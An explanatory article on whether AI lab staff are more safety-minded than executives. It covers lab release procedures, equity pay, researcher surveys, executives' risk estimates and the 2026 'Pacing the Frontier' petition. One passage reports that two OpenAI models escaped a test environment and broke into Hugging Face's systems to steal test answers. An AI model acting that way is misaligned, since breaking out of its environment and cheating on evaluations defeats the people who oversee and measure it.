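# Do AI lab employees care more about safety than executives, and can they reduce risk?

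## Who runs an AI lab, and what is claimed about its employees?

An AI lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their leaders publicly warn that such models could do catastrophic harm, but continue to compete to build them. Laws in California and the European Union now require the labs to document how they handle the most serious risks, in documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the companies still decide what to train and release.

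People who want to restrain these companies therefore often look to their employees, who have written open letters, opposed military contracts and resigned in protest. A common view is that employees worry more about danger than executives do, gain less from a rising share price and find it easier to admit a mistake. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, puts the case most confidently, calling the talent at AI labs "both society's first line of defense and its last". How much employees can protect society depends partly on what a lab allows them to decide.

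### Who decides what a lab trains and releases

Executives make the largest decisions because they control the budget. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, as the Brookings author concedes, and no researcher can spend that without the consent of the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. Executives can also decide to delay releases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

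A lab's executives answer to a board of directors, which can hire and dismiss the chief executive and oversees the company without running it day to day. Investors provide the money, and in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against the public good. Shareholders generally dislike this legal form because it leaves more power with the board, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), published shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Investors in such a lab do not approve individual models, but they can refuse further funding or sell their shares, and the article predicted that the listing would bring new pressure for profit. Anthropic has also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in electing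 the board. Its trustees come from outside the company, and Anthropic has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in it.

Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who write the code and settle many details of how a model behaves and how the company tests it. Safety staff have the job of finding or reducing danger. For example, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a job listing for OpenAI's head of preparedness, whose work includes setting out how a model could cause severe harm, testing whether it has dangerous abilities, and determining when it needs more safeguards or limits on its release. The results are used in deciding whether and how to launch the model, but somebody else usually makes that decision.

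### A release procedure in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of who that is. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model and some that only staff use, and in it the company must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic does not publish a report with each new model, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly.

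Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments afterwards.

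The board and the Trust get a say beforehand in one situation. Both must approve the report if a marginal-risk argument, which holds that the company's model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, described the trigger in an earlier version more loosely, as a decision resting "partly" on marginal risk. The difference could matter because the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, and so presumably has a large say in whether the argument's role was major.

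At least 200 employees below that level see the final report without redactions, and everyone with regular clearance sees a version with few redactions. Any member of staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, and can choose who receives the complaint. These rights don't give any employee, or the safety staff as a group, a veto. The Responsible Scaling Officer is formally a member of staff but approves releases, and so belongs with the executives.

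OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group consists of leaders from across the company, so even the formal advisers are not rank-and-file staff. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

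Accounts of that committee's power differ. OpenAI stated in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025), which interviewed the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, described a four-member panel that can halt releases it finds unsafe. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the committee as having "final authority" over releases. OpenAI's documents support the narrower reading, in which leadership decides on releases and the committee can stop them.

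Public release is also a late point to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the stages its models currently go through. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to everyday use by staff, and again before it goes to customers, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The move to staff use is already a large step, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

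The rules for training are newer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documentation. The company offered early guidelines and was still working on a framework to put them into effect.

### How employees come to own part of the company

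Labs pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options (rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance) or other pay whose value follows the company's. A successful launch may therefore make an engineer with equity richer by persuading investors that the company is worth more.

Employees usually come to own their promised equity gradually, on a schedule called vesting. For example, an employer might promise an engineer $800,000 in shares, with a quarter vesting at the end of each year for four years. If she leaves after two years and the share price has not changed, she keeps $400,000 in shares and loses the other $400,000.

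Even vested shares can be hard to sell, because a private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which employees may sell some of their shares to investors. An employee who expects a tender offer soon has a reason not to resign before it, and perhaps a reason not to quarrel with management. Shares become easier to sell once the company goes public, although employees may have to wait some months first.

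### The argument for looking to employees

The Brookings author argues that, in companies generally, employees often care about different things than leaders do. In the author's view, employees hear more from critics, have less ego at stake in changing their minds, and have less incentive to maximise the value of the stock "at all costs". They also come from a wider range of backgrounds and work closest to the technology, so they may notice a flaw before their bosses do. They have unusual power because people with their skills are scarce. The author concludes that employees "may care more" about the risks of AI and may be readier to make sacrifices for their values.

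The author words this cautiously, and concedes elsewhere that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone and that people who resign make room for others, often with similar ideas. The author also describes the line between worker and owner in technology companies as "more of a gradient". This considerably weakens the point about stock, because an engineer with a large holding has much the same reason as an owner to want the price to rise.

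The commentary's evidence consists of episodes and conversations, with no survey and no comparison of employees with executives on the same question. Staff have asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company and have pushed executives into creating oversight bodies, and people at several labs told the author that the piece was broadly right. In another episode, staff threatened to leave en masse and so brought back a chief executive whom the board had fired. That is good evidence that employees have power, but not that they use it for safety.

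It also matters somewhat that the commentary's author is a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists make their living by backing new companies, and the commentary treats employees who leave to found rival labs as healthy pressure on the old ones. A new lab may be more careful than the one its founders left, or it may simply add another competitor.

The argument joins four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

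1. Preferences differ by rank. On average, employees would give up more speed, revenue or capability for safety than executives would.
2. Money explains the difference, because executives gain more from a rising share price.
3. Ego explains the difference, because executives have more of themselves invested in the present course and hear less criticism of it.
4. Employees can turn their preferences into lower risk, and do.

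If employees do turn out to be more cautious than executives, the cause could be a selection effect rather than pay or pride. A selection effect is a difference that comes from who joins, stays or rises, not from what the job does to a person. For example, a lab might recruit worried researchers and promote the least worried among them. Reformers would need to know the cause, since changing how a lab pays its executives would do little about who gets promoted.

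Cautious employees also may not be able to reduce risk, because executives can overrule them. Employees who are no more cautious than executives could still prevent an accident if a few of them noticed a fault and refused to let it pass. And employees with real power might use it to speed up development.

### What it means to care more

"Caring about safety" can mean a belief about how likely harm is, a safety preference (how much speed, revenue or capability a person would give up to make serious harm less likely), or a willingness to make personal sacrifices for that preference. Writers on AI labs often switch between these meanings, and the Brookings author moves from caring more to making sacrifices in a single sentence.

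Two hypothetical engineers, Mira and Tom, work on the same model. They agree that releasing it now carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and that three more months of testing would bring that down to 1%. Mira wants to wait, but Tom wants to release it now because hospitals would have the model three months sooner and the company would have the revenue.

Mira and Tom have the same beliefs, so more evidence about the odds would not settle their disagreement, which is over how bad the accident would be compared with the delay. Testing removes one percentage point of risk. If *H* is the harm of the accident and *C* the harm of the delay, waiting is worthwhile on average when 0.01 × *H* is greater than *C*. This means the accident must be more than a hundred times as bad as the delay, which Mira thinks it is and Tom does not.

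If the company sides with Tom, Mira could resign in protest, but she would lose $400,000 in unvested shares. She might stay even if she still thinks the release was wrong, because she doesn't want to lose that much money or doubts that leaving would change anything.

Evidence about one of these attitudes is therefore weak evidence about the others. A survey question about the chance of catastrophe measures belief. Asking whether the company should slow down comes closer to measuring preference, but respondents give up nothing by saying yes. A resignation is stronger evidence, though someone who has already sold several million dollars of shares gives up less financial security by leaving than a new recruit does. Amodei's pause is some evidence of a safety preference at the top of Anthropic, since holding back models delays revenue, but a company may also profit from a reputation for caution.

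A person's beliefs about AI risk are, by themselves, a poor guide to what that person will do. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, as Jordan News reported. In September 2026 he nonetheless joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and the foundation gave him a seat on the Safety and Security Committee. Someone else with the same view of the danger might have refused to work with OpenAI.

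## What do employees and executives say about AI risk when asked?

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which employees and executives at the same labs answered the same questions about AI risk. Such a survey would be the simplest way to learn whether employees worry more. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to better protect AI employees, has invited staff at six leading labs to take an anonymous survey, but it mainly covers how they raise concerns, and no results appear to have come out.

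A survey comparing lab employees with executives would be hard to run well. Each lab has only a handful of executives, so an answer labelled "executive, Anthropic" would barely be anonymous, and averages over eight or ten people would be unreliable. The closest evidence is surveys of AI researchers in general, interviews with a few lab researchers, executives' public statements, and insiders' guesses about their colleagues. Most of it covers how likely or how worrying people think harm is, with very little on what they would give up to prevent it.

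### Researchers in companies and universities

The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number of people invited.

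About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or government. The company group could include anyone at a firm whose staff publish AI papers, so it is much broader than AI lab staff.

When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people replied in their own words. The team sorted the replies by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of replies, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, which here means catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human direction, worried 4.0%. These last two groups may overlap because a reply could fall into as many as three categories.

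Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. This is weak evidence about AI labs. The 3.4% who named it were roughly 126 people. If the share was the same everywhere, only about 30 of them worked outside universities, and perhaps very few of those worked at an AI lab.

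Industry researchers did differ from academics on some other points. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely than other respondents to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. But 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their text or images, nearly as many as the 47% of academics, even though such a rule would cost AI companies a lot of money.

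O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. The figure shows that AI researchers rarely mention extinction first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can see a real chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm.

Researchers give different answers when a survey asks for a probability. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers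 as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

Who chooses to answer can affect the results even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people arriving at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a median answer in the range of 40–60% to a similar question. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably came from who turns up to an event about AI and extinction. A survey of lab employees would have the same problem if worried employees were more likely to take part.

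The University College London data also suggest that belief in powerful AI is not a reliable sign of caution. About half of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried people and those who want speed may be different people within the group, but a lab full of people who expect AGI could easily have more of both than a university department does.

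Two older surveys are now mostly of historical interest. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, and 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues at GovAI asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether labs should adopt a long list of safety practices, such as outside audits. Lab respondents supported these practices somewhat more, on average, than the others did. But GovAI chose whom to invite, and it compared respondents by employer rather than by rank.

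### Safety researchers and other technical staff

Job type seems to make more difference than employer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. These are the average ratings for five of them:

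| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

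The survey seems to have included only about seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since the groups' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and one-fourteenth respectively. One industry respondent moving from one end of the scale to the other would shift the industry average by almost 0.3, which is the whole difference between industry and academia on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers differ from everyone else by around two points on some statements, which is too much for one or two answers to explain. However, most of the safety researchers had come through a fellowship in Cambridge, so their views may not be typical of safety staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

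Field also asked people when AGI should be built, which comes closer to measuring safety preferences than the other questions do. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

An employee who says their company should take catastrophic risks seriously may still think that the people warning about them exaggerate. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

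Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they do not know the arguments. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

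The survey also included an experiment. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked for the ratings again. Three of the readings were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The ratings barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result fits a selection effect at least as well as it fits ignorance. Worried people may go into safety work, rather than become worried by doing it. If so, moving an unconcerned engineer or executive closer to the safety team might not do much to change their mind.

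### Interviews with lab researchers

Interviews give more detail about the labs themselves, but they cover very few people. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading labs at the time and four had done so before. All eleven were research scientists, so the study has no executives to compare them with.

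The 25 researchers were asked whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement, perhaps very quickly. Twenty counted this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The clearest divide was between labs and universities. Researchers at labs discussed the possibility regularly at work, while academics were more sceptical, and some thought that raising it could damage a career.

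Several lab researchers also said that their leaders started or encouraged these discussions. One said that leaders "talk openly about them, and bring them up on their own". Another said that the conversations were "encouraged by the top", even among colleagues who did not believe in AGI.

The sample probably makes the labs look better than they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked for up to an hour of conversation about a subject that indifferent employees might have found silly. Participants could also review their quotations before publication. Although they were anonymous, researchers who think well of their company's leaders are perhaps more likely to agree to such an interview.

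One interviewee, a start-up founder who did not work at a lab, said that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. If the founder is right, an executive could share a researcher's estimate of the danger and still decide differently, because raising the money is the executive's job.

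### What executives say in public

Almost everything known about executives' views on catastrophe comes from what they have chosen to say in public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, but its list is second-hand and draws partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI.

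Amodei's and Musk's figures are well above the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers, and LeCun's is far below it. But these aren't all estimates of the same thing. "Really, really badly" could include disasters short of extinction, and Amodei gave no deadline. The same list gives Amodei's estimate as 10–25% and Musk's as 10–30%, so even one person's number can change with the occasion or with who reports it.

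Anthropic is the one lab where an executive and a senior member of the safety staff have both given recent figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. His number is lower than Amodei's, but it is for a worse outcome over a shorter period, so the two statements don't show which of them is more worried.

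Other executives have given no figure, or have changed their tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that year he urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reports that by 2025 he was more optimistic in public and told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the report is part of its assessment of AI companies. Altman may have become less worried, come to dislike licensing as a remedy, or found that warnings were bad for business.

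Executives' silence about AI risk is just as hard to interpret. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index noted that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. The leaders of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, also don't discuss these risks, but the Chinese government had told the company not to speak to the media without approval.

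People who answer anonymous surveys have little to gain from distorting their answers. An executive who gives an estimate in an interview is also addressing investors, regulators and possible recruits. A high risk estimate can make the company's technology sound powerful and its leaders sound responsible, which may help it hire researchers who worry about safety. It can also frighten customers and invite regulation. When Hubinger's estimate spread online a few weeks before Anthropic planned to go public, some people thought it was a publicity blunder and others thought it was marketing. Because these pressures could push a public estimate up or down, readers can't simply correct for the bias to find out what the executive really thinks. Employees who speak under their own names face some of the same pressures.

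### What insiders think their colleagues believe

Insiders' accounts are the only evidence about ordinary employees, who don't sign public statements or give interviews. An OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao described his colleagues' views in a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about how a company can act recklessly even if its employees don't want it to. He guessed, without giving percentages, that the "vast majority" of people at OpenAI do not consider extinction from AGI a serious possibility, and that "probably a majority" do not really take AGI seriously.

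Another commenter called it "insane", though not surprising, that lab heads were publicly warning about extinction while most of their staff apparently didn't take them seriously. The researcher replied that this was normal because most people treat a job as a job. The average Amazon employee, he wrote, probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had worked there, and groups of recruits brought habits from Google or Amazon with them. In a company growing that fast, leaders would struggle to make everyone share their beliefs even if they tried.

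Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a similar impression in 2022, also without survey data. He thought only a minority of employees would name reducing existential risk as their top reason for joining, though considerably more would name reducing risk of some kind or doing good more generally. People who joined to work on safety were more likely than the rest to be strongly motivated by existential risk. Altman and another executive read a draft of Hilton's comments. Hilton has since warned that many of the comments no longer hold. Reasons for joining are also an incomplete guide to what employees believe about the danger, since some became concerned after they arrived.

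If these two impressions are roughly right, they count against the idea that employees worry more than executives, at least about extinction and at OpenAI. The median employee there may be less worried than Altman sounded in 2023. A few safety researchers may be far more worried than anyone in management, and outsiders could easily mistake them for typical staff because they are the ones who write essays and talk to journalists.

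A government-commissioned report found significant safety concerns among workers at some leading AI labs. One of its co-authors called the level of concern "difficult to overstate" in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). This may be consistent with the OpenAI researcher's guess, because an employee can think a company is careless about security or testing without expecting human extinction. Employees with complaints are also presumably more willing to talk to an investigator.

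Attitudes to risk also differ between labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote in his public resignation in September 2026 that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic staff understand the risks well (Fortune, 2026). Coxon was explaining why he had left, so he had reason to be harsh, but he is unusual in having worked at both companies. An average across all labs would hide this difference, and in a survey that compared OpenAI's employees with Anthropic's executives, a difference between the companies would look like one between employees and executives.

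Hiring and departures may explain part of it. According to the OpenAI researcher, many people who are convinced of extinction risk refuse to join the company, and those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported a wave of departures among OpenAI's AGI safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, suspected that many of the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. If 20 of a company's 100 employees are very worried, and unworried people replace ten of them, the share of very worried staff falls from 20% to 10% without anyone changing their mind. Each resignation over safety is therefore evidence that some employees cared a great deal, but it leaves the remaining staff a little less concerned on average.

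Where most employees take the danger seriously, they may still want to keep building AI. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Qureshi, summarising a podcast with a writer who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, similarly reports that the researchers acknowledge the risks but keep building. Some of them are indifferent to, or even prefer, a future in which AIs rather than humans are in charge. These researchers might give a high estimate of the chance that humans lose control and still see little reason to slow down.

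## What do staff petitions and inside reports show about the split?

A petition can show more than a survey about what people want because its signers agree to one specific request, often under their own names. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of AI development. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, which is some evidence against the view that employees and executives are opposing camps.

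### A request for the means to slow down

The signers asked only that the US government back international work on technical and legal means to "deliberately pace" AI development as AI systems take over more of the research. Their reasons were that automated research might speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors keep going.

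The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party able to check that every company was really slowing down. A person could therefore sign while thinking the present speed was fine.

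This modest wording probably attracted many signatures, but it also makes each one less informative. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for leaving the worst dangers vague so that people who disagree about them could sign together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought this vagueness was "softpedaling".

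The timing probably helped too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The shock may have led some people to sign who might not have a month before.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), only 190 more than on the first day. If fear of their employers had been the main thing stopping people from signing, the endorsements should perhaps have brought in more signatures. But some supporters may have felt that one more name would add little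 once the statement was in the news.

The US government's first reaction was fairly open, with President Donald Trump suggesting further controls on AI development, Semafor reported. On 4 August the White House met AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risk (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The framework was already finished, so it is unlikely to have been a response to the petition. One member of Congress backed the signers the same day, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

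By September, the administration was much less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei, Altman and Musk then asked the industry to slow down, and two days later Trump dismissed the idea (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, because he said China would overtake the United States (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

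Bessent and Johnson rejected a pause, which the petition had not requested. In these remarks, neither man addressed its narrower request for research into how to verify a slowdown. A government that wants to stay ahead of China could still pay for that research, in case it ever needs a slowdown.

### How much of each workforce signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the first day's list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and this copy gives the number of signers from each company. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, looked up how many people LinkedIn listed as working at three of the companies that day. Dividing the number of signers by the LinkedIn count gives the share of each workforce that signed.

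| Company | Signers on the first day | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Anonymous signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | about 128 (24%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | about 58 (18%) |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | about 67 (35%) |

Across the three companies, 1,054 of about 26,000 people signed, or 4%. The headcounts are rough because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update when they leave. Google's figure is the least reliable because the headcount seems to be for Google DeepMind alone, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security chief in its cloud business. The share of Google DeepMind's own staff who signed must therefore be somewhat lower than 1.9%. Another 62 signers worked at Meta, which employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on training AI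 models.

These shares are lower bounds on support for the request. If 9.6% of Anthropic's staff signed, at least about that share supported it, but the true figure could be 15% or 90%. Unlike a survey, a petition doesn't record how many people said no. The employees who didn't sign this one include opponents, people who never saw it, people who thought it too weak and people who don't sign petitions. The organisers had collected more than a thousand names before most of the public had heard of the statement, so many employees outside the organisers' networks may have had no chance to sign on the first day.

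Even as a lower bound, the figure for Anthropic may be too high. Signing is easy when the chief executive has signed too, and a few people may have signed out of loyalty or to please their managers. This could also explain part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but part probably reflects a real difference in concern, since Coxon had found Anthropic's staff more alert to the danger.

Anonymous signers made a large difference to the count. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, and without them Anthropic's share would fall from 9.6% to about 7.3%. Google's signers were the most likely to stay anonymous, which fits with OpenAI and Anthropic endorsing the statement while Google apparently did not. But about a quarter of Anthropic's signers also withheld their names, even though their chief executive's name was near the top of the list. They can't all have feared their employer's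 reaction to the petition, and some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or journalists.

Many people preferred to stay anonymous on a petition that two of the employers welcomed, so a petition attacking an employer would presumably deter many more from signing. A low number of names on such a petition would be poor evidence that staff were content. Readers also cannot check whether an anonymous signer is a researcher, a salesperson or a vice-president.

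### Which executives signed

The statement's website describes the signers as "employees", but some are executives. About 15 of the 867 named signers on the first day had co-founded their company or held a title of vice-president or above. Besides Amodei, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the later list included Ilya Sutskever of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, formerly of OpenAI.

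Senior people seem to have signed at a higher rate than their staff. At Anthropic, five of the small group of co-founders signed on the first day, compared with about one in ten of the whole workforce. But thezvi thought that the organisers had concentrated on well-known people, and people who are asked directly are more likely to sign than those who have to find the petition themselves. The difference therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's founders care more about safety than its engineers do.

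Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was among the named signers on the first day, and later news reports highlighting the best-known signers did not mention them. Their absence is weak evidence about their views. On the second day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He said pacing was "in everyone's interest".

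Hassabis had made his own proposal for a standards body that would review the most advanced models before their release, and rivals including Altman praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who signed the petition, named Hassabis in her comment as a leader who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

OpenAI helped draft the petition and then endorsed it, so its employees were hardly putting pressure on management by signing. Executives and employees were asking the government for something both groups wanted.

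The sharpest public disagreement was between executives. Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed the petition and wrote in his comment that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. The day he signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zuckerberg said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". He presented wide access to powerful AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

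thezvi noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the list of employers, yet Musk called for a slowdown in September. His staff may have agreed with him but not been invited to sign, or they may have known that he dislikes petitions. The statement shows differences between companies more clearly than any difference between staff and executives, and it gives no sign that single-minded management held back a cautious workforce at Meta or xAI.

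### Safety staff and everyone else

The petition doesn't show whether safety staff signed at a higher rate than their colleagues, because many signers gave no job title and many others used "member of technical staff", which at Anthropic and OpenAI covers almost any researcher or engineer. Safety staff are prominent near the top of the list, but the signers also include recruiters, salespeople, a labour economist, a company lawyer, and people whose work makes models more capable. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the models themselves were doing more of this work every month, and that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately".

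Seventy signers left comments on the first day, and their views differed widely even though they had signed the same request. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on the risk that OpenAI's models develop aims of their own, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

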